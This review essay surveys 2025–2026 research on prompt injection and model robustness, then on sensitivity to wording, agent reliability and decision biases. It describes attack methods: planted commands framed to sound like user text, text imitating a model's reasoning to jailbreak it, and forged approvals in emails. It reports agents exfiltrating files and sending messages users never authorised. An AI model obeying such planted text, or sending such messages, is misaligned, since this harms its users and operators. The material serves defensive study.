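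Role tags began as a way to get language models to answer questions, not as a security measure. Ye and colleagues explain that early models might respond to a simple sum by writing another sum, so people started to label the parts of a prompt as "User" and "Assistant". Developers later replaced these labels with formal tags that software inserts and users can't control. They then used the tags for more and more purposes, including ranking sources by authority.

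### Role confusion

A model can resist a planted command by registering that it came from a web page, however it is worded, or by recognising it as similar to attacks in its training data. A model that relies on the second method could miss a new kind of attack. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two methods, because the model declines either way. Ye and colleagues therefore measured how models represent the source of a text internally.

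The researchers trained a role probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations for one token and estimates which role the token belongs to. For training data, they made five copies of each passage of ordinary web text and wrapped each copy in the tags of a different role: system, user, reasoning, reply or tool. Because the words were identical in all five copies, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. In real conversations, user text carries user tags and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could have learned the style instead.

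The probes' scores nevertheless depended on how the text sounded. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning with correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The researchers then put user-style text from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, as happens when an agent comes across a planted command. In four models, the probes still gave this text a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text, and at most a 20 per cent probability of being tool output.

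Probe readings need support from behavioural evidence to prove that a model confuses text that sounds like a user with text tagged as user. A probe measures activity along a direction, and the direction for "tagged as user" may overlap with a separate one for "sounds like a user", as Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The model might still distinguish the two through other activations that the probe ignores.

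That support comes from 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file while it was summarising a web page. The researchers embedded the same command in 212 framings, which changed how strongly the probe classified it as user text. The success rate was 2 per cent in the band with the least measured confusion and 70 per cent in the band with the most. Some framings may also have worked for other reasons, although the relationship remained when the researchers controlled for the type of framing.

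A second experiment used text that imitated a model's own reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, six models from 2025 had complied with at most 4 per cent of plain requests and standard jailbreaks. With the imitation added, three of them complied more than 80 per cent of the time, and three versions of GPT-5 complied between 17 and 52 per cent of the time. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, succeeding 60 per cent of the time compared with 63 per cent. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the imitation, success fell from 61 to 10 per cent, and the probe's average reasoning score for the planted text fell from 79 to 29 per cent. This is better causal evidence than the agent experiment because the argument stayed constant while the style changed. It seems that models give text the authority of the role it imitates.

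A token's position also matters. Other researchers had noticed that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. Ye and colleagues found that the further a token was from the start of the text, the less their probes classified it as system text. Inserting system tags made no difference.

Developers could keep training models to recognise each new attack, but Ye and colleagues warn that a model that can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation would have to treat both as suspect. Similarly, a model that guards against theft by treating every request to upload a file as suspicious will sometimes refuse its own user. The probe results cover only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate roles better.

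### The defence trilemma

Instead of changing the model, an operator can put a filter in front of it that rewrites risky prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that one class of filter can't be perfect. They assign each prompt x a danger score f(x), based on how the model behaves when it receives x, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. The filter D turns each prompt into another prompt. They consider three properties:

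- continuity, meaning that D turns similar prompts into similar prompts;
- preservation of utility, meaning that D(x) = x for every safe prompt;
- completeness, meaning that f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

No filter has all three if the danger score is continuous, both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and the space of prompts is connected, which means that it is all in one piece. (The space must also meet a technical condition that ordinary spaces satisfy.)

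A line from 0 to 1 shows why. Each point is a prompt whose danger score equals its position, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The filter has to leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. These prompts approach 0.5, so a continuous filter must also leave 0.5 unchanged. Its score is not below the threshold, so the filter is incomplete. In the general proof, the filter likewise leaves the whole safe region unchanged, and continuity extends this to the region's edge.

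The failure can be very small. On the same line, a filter could reflect every prompt above 0.5 across that point, so that 0.7 becomes 0.3. This filter is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and makes every unsafe prompt safe. It fails only on the borderline prompt at 0.5. As Bhatt and colleagues point out, the theorem is harmless in practice if a model at the threshold politely refuses.

They also prove that clearly unsafe prompts survive under a further condition. Let z be a borderline prompt that the filter leaves alone, and d the distance from z to some other prompt x. Let K be the most by which the filter can stretch the distance between two prompts, and ℓ the most by which the score can change for each unit of distance that the filter moves a prompt. The filter can move x by at most (K + 1)d, so it can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. The prompt therefore stays unsafe if:

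> f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)d

The danger score has to rise faster than the filter can lower it. In the mirror example, K and ℓ are both 1, so the filter could lower the score by up to 2d, while the score rises by only d. The condition fails, so no clearly unsafe prompt has to remain.

Real prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the space of prompts is not connected. Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous function through a finite set of observed scores. But the borderline point may then lie between two real prompts and not be a prompt anyone could type. They also prove a version for finite sets, which avoids this problem. If a filter turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s and leaves s unchanged, both come out as s, so a complete filter must merge some prompts. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that such a filter is supposed to work this way, so the result is hardly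 a limit on security. It does mean that an operator who wants to detect attacks must examine the prompts before filtering them.

The theorem does not cover many real defences. A filter that refuses prompts is usually not continuous, because a slight change to a prompt can make the filter refuse it instead of accepting it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude blocklists, checks on the model's output, human review, safety training and changes to the model's architecture.

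The paper's experiments show how much continuity matters. The researchers sorted prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo into 82 groups, of which 66 were unsafe. A filter that could make abrupt jumps left 55 groups unsafe when it could move prompts only one step, but none when it could move them eight. With a smooth filter, 68 groups ended up unsafe, including all 3 that the theorem predicted. But the researchers designed this filter to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which danger falls fastest, so its poor performance is weak evidence about filters that anyone would deploy.

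### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, attribute the problem to the model itself. They start from the security requirement that decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool may depend on what an untrusted text means, but never on its encoding. For example, a request should lead to the same decision whether it is written in plain letters or in an unusual character set. They argue in three steps that training can't guarantee this.

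1. The model can't always recover where a text came from. Trusted and untrusted texts share a vocabulary, and each token has the same initial embedding in both. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the source is ½ × (1 − TV). Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of internal representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. At 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5 per cent of the time.
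2. Untrusted text enters the calculation of every decision. A model uses a mechanism called attention to form a weighted sum over the tokens in its input, and it has to give documents some weight in order to use them.
3. Training covers a finite number of encodings, while the same content can have infinitely many. Correct decisions on the encodings in the training data don't guarantee correct decisions on the rest.

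Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect behaviour. This follows if, as they assume, finite training is the only safeguard. But in the last lines of the proof, they go from "cannot guarantee" the same decision for a new encoding to claiming that the requirement fails for that encoding, which doesn't follow. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums can't prove that it will get every other sum right, but it still might.

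The first step also has a gap. System prompts and user messages certainly overlap in the initial embeddings, and Pant and colleagues found that 62 to 82 per cent of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also occurred in user messages. But they assume that the two kinds of text also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model makes its decisions. They support this assumption by measuring how far apart the two lie inside Llama 3.1 8B. However, this measure can be small for two sets of points that are close together without touching, so it can't establish overlap.

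They also argue that an attacker can forge role tags because the tags are tokens like any others, but this depends on the software around the model. If the software stops users and web pages from entering the reserved tokens, as Ye and colleagues assume, the complete input records where each passage came from. The weakness would then be that the model fails to use this information, and better training might help.

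A model could meet even the security requirement without resisting prompt injection. Pant and colleagues mostly treat two texts as equivalent if they differ only in encoding, so a model that obeyed every planted command, whatever its encoding, would fully satisfy the requirement. They also allow a broader definition based on relevance to the task, under which a document with a stray command could be equivalent to the same document without it. But then someone has to decide what is relevant, which is the difficulty that any definition of robustness faces.

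Their small behavioural test found no clear failure either. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five known attack techniques, although the length and wording of their replies changed.

The theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose attention structure blocks untrusted text from affecting control decisions, or systems in which other software authorises each action. An agent whose payments need approval from an ordinary program can therefore fall outside the theorem even if its language model is standard. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) proves such a limit for an agent's actions, but can only measure how well the text of its answers resists injection.

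### Claims that an agent cannot check

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim of fact, so labelling the email as data doesn't settle whether the agent should pay. If the claim is true, an agent that ignores it fails to do its job.

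Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the kind of information and the conditions under which it may flow. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can then succeed by falsifying one of these factors, for example by inventing an approval that would make the action appropriate if it were real.

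The proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, the approval is genuine, and in the other, an attacker has invented it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability p in both. It errs with probability p when the approval is false, by acting, and with probability 1 − p when the approval is genuine, by not acting. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or higher.

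The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on how often an agent faces two situations that it can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem doesn't show that such a pair exists in every deployment. In the refund case, the agent could resolve the ambiguity by asking the user or checking a signed record. They expect the problem to grow as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can invent any number of contexts and each check covers only some of them. That seems plausible for an assistant that handles all of someone's email, but less so for an agent that can only pay invoices that match an existing order.

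In the main experiment, a language model wrote and revised emails to make an assistant send a message that its user had not authorised. These emails succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for unoptimised emails. But the assistant's system prompt told it to act without asking the user, so the result describes agents that have to judge the claims in an email without being able to check with the user.

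Other results suggest that a model will often reply to an email even without a false claim of permission. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply to 49.8 per cent of neutral emails and to 54.0 per cent of those that falsely claimed permission. SecAlign, a version of this model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 85.1 and 88.2 per cent respectively. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training may have targeted the typical form of injected commands, or may have been designed for simpler rules than those in their system prompt.

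Models sent far fewer unauthorised messages when the user set clearer limits. In 100 scenarios without an attacker, an email thread combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65 per cent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

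### Does a proof of failure give a failure rate?

A proof that some failure exists doesn't show how often it occurs. Bhatt and colleagues calculate a minimum size for the region at or just below the threshold, but this minimum shrinks rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. With ten dimensions and plausible-looking values for the other quantities, the guaranteed volume can be less than a billionth of a unit cube. Volume is also a poor guide to frequency, because neither users nor attackers choose prompts evenly from the whole space.

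Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's result doesn't determine an overall error rate either. Suppose that one in a thousand approvals is false and the agent can't check any of them. An agent that always acts errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, while one that never acts errs in 99.9 per cent. Both rates are consistent with the theorem. The first agent's rate is far lower, but it will rise if an attacker notices that false approvals work and starts sending more of them.

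Rates therefore have to be measured by experiment, and they vary widely. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed by a factor of more than ten on the same email threads, even though both take instructions and documents in the same prompt. The proofs are more useful for showing what a guarantee would require. An operator who needs a guarantee must give up one of the proofs' assumptions, for example by refusing some legitimate requests, checking claims against outside records or taking the final decision away from the model.

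### Building the separation into the model

Another response is to change the architecture so that each token's representation includes its source. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two possible embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. Software assigns the role according to where the text came from, so nothing written in a document can change that role.

The data embedding is a rotated copy of the instruction embedding. The method divides the embedding's numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). For example, if a token's embedding contains the pair (3, 1) in an instruction, it contains (−1, 3) in a document. Rotation preserves lengths and distances and adds no parameters to learn. Developers can apply it to an existing model, then fine-tune the model to learn what the rotation means.

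To measure how well a model separates instructions from data, Zverev and colleagues inserted an unrelated instruction into either the main instruction or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction when it is in the main instruction but ignores it when it is in the data. They compared ASIDE versions of six models with ordinary versions that marked the data with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points, mostly with little loss of usefulness, although the training data contained no attacks.

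With ASIDE, prompt injection succeeded less often but still sometimes worked. On two sets of attacks hidden in documents, the average success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent and from 15.3 to 8.8 per cent. On two others, it fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent and from 45 to 36 per cent. The success rate of attacks that users typed in directly fell less, and it did not fall on one of the four benchmarks for these attacks. All these tests used small models, single exchanges and existing benchmarks, so they don't show how well ASIDE would work in a long agent task.

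In a further experiment, the researchers gave the planted command its instruction embedding and changed nothing else. The model then carried out the command almost twice as often, which supports the proposed mechanism. The protection therefore comes partly from the rotation, not from the fine-tuning alone.

Pant and colleagues overstate what ASIDE does when they cite it as an example of the separation their theorem calls for. Its rotation reliably labels each token at the start, but the attention layers still mix trusted and untrusted text, and the model still has to learn to treat tokens according to their labels. ASIDE therefore removes the ambiguity in the first step of their argument, but the other two steps still apply. The attacks that still succeed are consistent with this reading.

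More recent designs separate the sources at later stages of processing. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) places the system prompt, the user's input and the model's reply in parallel streams. This lowered attack success on nearly every benchmark, at both model sizes tested, without training on attacks. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds learned gates that redistribute attention between trusted and untrusted tokens, and reports greater robustness to adaptive attacks than either ASIDE or SecAlign. Because the gates are learned, this robustness is again not guaranteed.

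All these designs need someone to decide which text counts as data. That is easy for a program that only summarises emails. But a user may ask an agent to follow the steps in a colleague's email, and some agents load instruction files written by third parties. Strict separation would block both uses, while looser separation would leave the agent to judge which instructions it may follow.

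## How much do harmless changes of wording alter answers?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when nobody is attacking the model and the prompt contains no stray instructions. This is easiest to measure on questions with a known right answer, such as school maths problems, because an answer that becomes wrong after a harmless change is clearly an error.

### Early tests of prompt format

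In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. They varied the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. For each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, they tried ten random layouts and calculated the spread, the accuracy under the best layout minus that under the worst.

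The median spread in accuracy between prompt layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, on a single task. The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after extra training in following instructions. No layout was best for every model, so the choice of layout could also decide which model seemed better. When either Llama 2 13B or the larger Llama 2 70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other had a 14 per cent chance of leading by at least two points under another.

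Other early studies changed the order or content of the prompt. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, summarises several of them. Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that the order of the worked examples affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues reordered the premises of deductive problems, which lowered accuracy by more than 30 per cent. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a single clause that seemed relevant to a maths problem but was not, and accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent. (A problem about the price of twelve pencils might mention, for instance, that three of them are short.)

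### How much of this is a scoring error?

Part of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers scored the answers. For multiple-choice questions, they often counted the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would have written. For open questions, they often looked for an exact string, so a correct answer worded differently could count as wrong. Under such scoring, a new prompt template that changes only the form of the answer can appear to reduce accuracy.

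Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. With probability scoring, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge compared each written reply with the right answer instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, but twelve scores with so small a standard deviation can't have such a wide range, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

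The rankings of the four open models also became more stable. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Sensitivity was low with both methods on a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional scoring software could already recognise equivalent expressions.

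The objection applies to the 76-point figure because Sclar and colleagues mostly scored by probability. The spreads were even larger when they required the reply to begin with the exact expected answer, which also suggests that rigid scoring inflates the effect.

But an average score can stay stable while individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Hua and colleagues asked people to mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all wrong on 73 per cent of questions. On the other 27 per cent, correctness varied with the template, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48 per cent. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability. That is reasonable for comparing average scores, but the figures are less reassuring for a person who asks one hard question once.

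Using a model as the judge also introduces a new source of error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models judged answers to 10 questions, 20 times under each of two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o mini preferred the same answer under both sets for 8 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so for 7. But choosing a preferred answer is less clear-cut than checking a reply against a known solution. Hua and colleagues' judge agreed closely with the human markers, and a different judge gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. Their correction to the average scores therefore probably holds, but the changes in individual answers still need an explanation.

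### Measuring a flip rate against repeated runs

Some of those changes might have occurred even with the same template. Suppose a model approves a particular loan application 90 per cent of the time under each of two wordings. If a tester submits the application once in each wording, the two results will differ 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). The tester would be wrong to attribute this flip rate to the wording, because it comes entirely from the model's randomness.

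More generally, let p be the chance of approval under the first wording and q the chance under the second. One run with each wording will disagree with probability:

> p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

When the possible answers are A and B, let p be the probability that the model answers A under the first wording, and q the probability under the second. Two runs with the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs with the second disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these repeated-run baselines from the flip rate between wordings leaves (p − q)².

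Flip rates are a weak way to detect moderate effects, because the excess over the average baseline is only the square of the change in approval probability. If the second wording lowers the chance of approval from 90 to 80 per cent, the flip rate is 26 per cent and the average baseline is 25 per cent, so a ten-point drop in the applicant's chances adds only one point. Running the case many times under each wording and comparing the approval rates directly works better. For a single case, distinguishing 90 from 80 per cent takes at least 100 runs per wording. An effect that pushes many cases in the same direction takes fewer runs per case to detect, because the tester can spread the runs across the cases.

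Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define a flip differently. *PSF-Med* (2026), which covers yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a flip if any paraphrase changes the answer. By that definition, comparing one original run of the loan application with five reworded runs would give a flip 47 per cent of the time, even though the wording still has no effect. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only answers that go from right to wrong after a change of names or number formats. Random variation also turns wrong answers into right ones, so counting only one direction can make it look like a loss of accuracy caused by the change.

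Repeated runs can show that a change affects the answers. To show that a particular detail matters, such as an applicant's name, a tester must also check that changing it affects the answers more than an arbitrary rewording does. In *Compared to What?* (2026), 14 effects were statistically significant against a baseline of repeated runs, but only two of these were significant against a baseline of paraphrases. The two tests also used different statistics, and the paper does not determine how much of the drop comes from the choice of baseline.

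### Why identical prompts give different answers

Most run-to-run variation comes from the random choice of tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Users can't change this setting on many reasoning models.

Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical replies to the same prompt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons, including rounding. Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can affect the last digits of the total. In the usual format for decimals, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. The chips that run a language model divide its sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

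Such tiny differences usually have no effect. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply may then differ. Hua and colleagues ran their models without random sampling, but rounding could still explain some of the changes they found. If each answer had an independent 1 per cent chance of changing, about 11 per cent of questions would show at least one change across 12 runs.

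### Recent models on questions with known answers

On easy questions, the strongest recent models have lost most of their sensitivity to wording. Golsefid had a language model rewrite 100 school maths problems in several ways and at five levels of severity, then checked automatically that the numbers and the right answers had not changed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with more weight on the more severe rewrites.

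| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |

The reasoning model o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within three points of their normal accuracy throughout. Differences of a few points mean little here, since phi4-mini, a small open model, did better with extra background than without it. Larger drops are harder to dismiss, such as the 21 points GPT-4o mini lost when the problem contained irrelevant sentences. These sentences had little effect on phi4-mini, but it lost 25 points when the problem contained typos. A model's general ability therefore doesn't predict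 which kind of disturbance will lower its accuracy.

Golsefid's overall figures, which are much worse, also include changes that are not harmless, such as conflicting instructions and impossible premises that leave a problem without an answer. At the highest severity o4-mini falls from 98 to 65 per cent, mostly because of the impossible premises. The three models other than phi4-mini objected to only 7 or 8 per cent of these premises and usually calculated a number for the rest.

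The test problems were fairly short even with added background, so the results provide little evidence about long documents. The problems also came without worked examples, so it remains unclear whether the order of examples still affects these models.

Average scores also change little on harder questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt contained only the question, another told the model to reason step by step as an expert instructor, and the third demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 per cent under all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0 per cent. However, these models made so few errors overall that the test can't show how wording affects their answers to questions that are difficult for them.

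Ku also shuffled the answer options. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong answers on only 5 questions. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, did so on 308 questions, or 30 per cent. Its accuracy rose only from 56.7 to 57.5 per cent because the changes in each direction almost cancelled out.

Most of the small model's changes were probably run-to-run variation. When Ku asked it each question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 35 per cent of questions. Even if only one of the five answers differed on each of the other questions, two random runs would disagree on 26 per cent of all questions. That is close to the 30 per cent after shuffling, but the comparison is rough because the first figure counts different letters and the second counts changes in correctness. The small model writes out its reasoning as the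 larger models do, so written reasoning alone does not make answers stable.

### Are agents becoming more reliable?

An agent takes many steps to complete a task, so a small difference at the start can affect every later step. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and also tested five paraphrases of its instructions. In further tests, they made tools fail at random or changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields.

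They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same;
- robustness, or how much accuracy remains after paraphrases, tool failures and changes to the agent's environment;
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, or how often the agent breaks its rules and how serious the violations are.

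If an agent completes a task in a share p of runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which equals one minus twice the chance that two runs have different outcomes. A task that the agent completes 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. Prompt robustness is the accuracy with paraphrased instructions divided by the accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1. Because this ratio compares averages, it misses the effects of paraphrases that help on some tasks and hurt equally on others.

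Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare but severe failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to paraphrased instructions varied widely. The newest models showed modest improvement. After a paraphrase, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer-service tasks allow only a few sensible actions, while an agent searching the open web for GAIA may respond to slightly different wording with an entirely different search.

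Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. Another possible explanation is the consistency formula, which gives a score of 1 to an agent that always or never completes a task, but 0.04 to one that completes it 60 per cent of the time. As models improve, their consistency on a hard task can therefore fall before it rises. This may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability, but it doesn't explain the sensitivity to paraphrases.

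Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents with equal accuracy can differ in how usable they are. For example, if two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time but only one always fails on the same tasks, its operator can give those tasks to someone else, while the other agent's operator needs a warning before each failure. Reliability might eventually follow from capability, since a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues note that current agents are far from perfect. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at identifying which tasks they got wrong.

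## Which irrelevant details sway a model's decisions?

Experts may disagree about whom to interview for a job or whether a patient needs to see a doctor, so researchers who study such decisions often can't just count errors. Instead, they test for decision bias by varying irrelevant details. Many of these details come from psychology, where Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s and 1980s that such details sway people, so some studies can compare models with humans.

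### The order of options

Most language models work from left to right, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that this makes some dependence on order unavoidable. Suppose a text has four tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the fourth's, or about 2.1 in total. The fourth receives only a quarter of its own. An option near the start of a prompt can therefore influence more of the calculation than one near the end.

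The proof shows that reordering some inputs must change the output probabilities, but it doesn't establish the size or direction of the change. Real models don't divide their attention equally, and the order can favour the later option. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of resume-screening models, four models compared pairs of resumes in both orders. All four picked the stronger resume significantly more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first, so position could outweigh qualifications. When the models chose one of four resumes, the strongest was still the most likely to be picked, but its chances depended on its place in the list.

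Telling a model that a detail is arbitrary doesn't seem to reduce the detail's influence. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) had GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judge how similar items were. The models favoured certain positions and certain labels, and telling them that the order and labels were random reduced neither bias.

Averaging over all possible orders would completely remove the effect of order. That takes two runs for two resumes, but more than 3.6 million for ten. Wu and colleagues calculate that a random sample of 100 orders approximates this average with an expected error of at most 5 percentage points.

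### Anchoring on an earlier number

In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those who saw 65. Psychologists call this pull towards an earlier number anchoring. Wu and colleagues put similar questions to 12 models after text that contained an implausible number. The six models they list scored between 38 and 51 per cent on their measure of anchoring, but these were old models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

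An anchor can easily enter a business process when a model judge scores a text, sends it back for revision and scores it again with the first score still in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with eight models, which rated 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the texts stayed the same but the prompt added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

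| Model judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The score fell for seven of the eight judges by more than the choice of texts could explain, though only barely for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. A small fall in the score can still matter if many texts are close to the pass mark, as the figures for Gemma suggest.

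Classic anchoring would make an earlier score of 1.0 pull the new score down further than an earlier score of 3.9. On a summary, GPT-4.1's score did rise by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. But on a piece of creative writing, the probability that its score began with a 5 fell from 93 per cent to almost zero, whatever the earlier score was. That looks more like a reaction to being told that the text had already failed once. A human examiner might reasonably react the same way, because texts that have failed before are probably worse on average. The researchers did not tell the judges that the earlier scores were random. The operator's problem is that the second score is no longer an independent check on the first.

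Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran an experiment on 441 real cases, with their correct labels, from a business that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 reassessed 222 cases that the original classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6 per cent of them when it saw only the case, but 11.3 per cent when the prompt also contained the earlier wrong label. On the other 219 cases, which the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent when the prompt contained a false earlier label.

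Warning the model to disregard the earlier verdict eliminated the average loss of accuracy on these cases. On the summary, however, the score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the fall to 0.63 points. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is more reliable, where the process allows it.

### Gain and loss framing

A treatment with a 60 per cent chance of success has a 40 per cent chance of failure. The two descriptions give the same information, but one draws attention to the gain and the other to the loss. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (October 2026) reported how this affects models' advice on important decisions. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights, such as whether to adopt a treatment or make an investment.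 Each scenario came with four different chances of success, and seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The recommendation changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 per cent of cases. Only 0.63 per cent switched directly between yes and no. When the prompt stated the chance of failure, "uncertain" became "no" in 1,301 cases and "yes" became "uncertain" in another 681. These two shifts make up 92 per cent of all changes, so the loss version consistently made models less favourable to the proposed action. It also made them more confident, since "no" often replaced "uncertain".

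GPT-4o mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63 per cent of cases, followed by GPT-5 at 33 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B had the lowest rates, at 23 and 22 per cent. The framing had more effect when success was unlikely. At a 20 per cent chance of success, the loss version raised the models' risk rating by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.11 points at 80 per cent.

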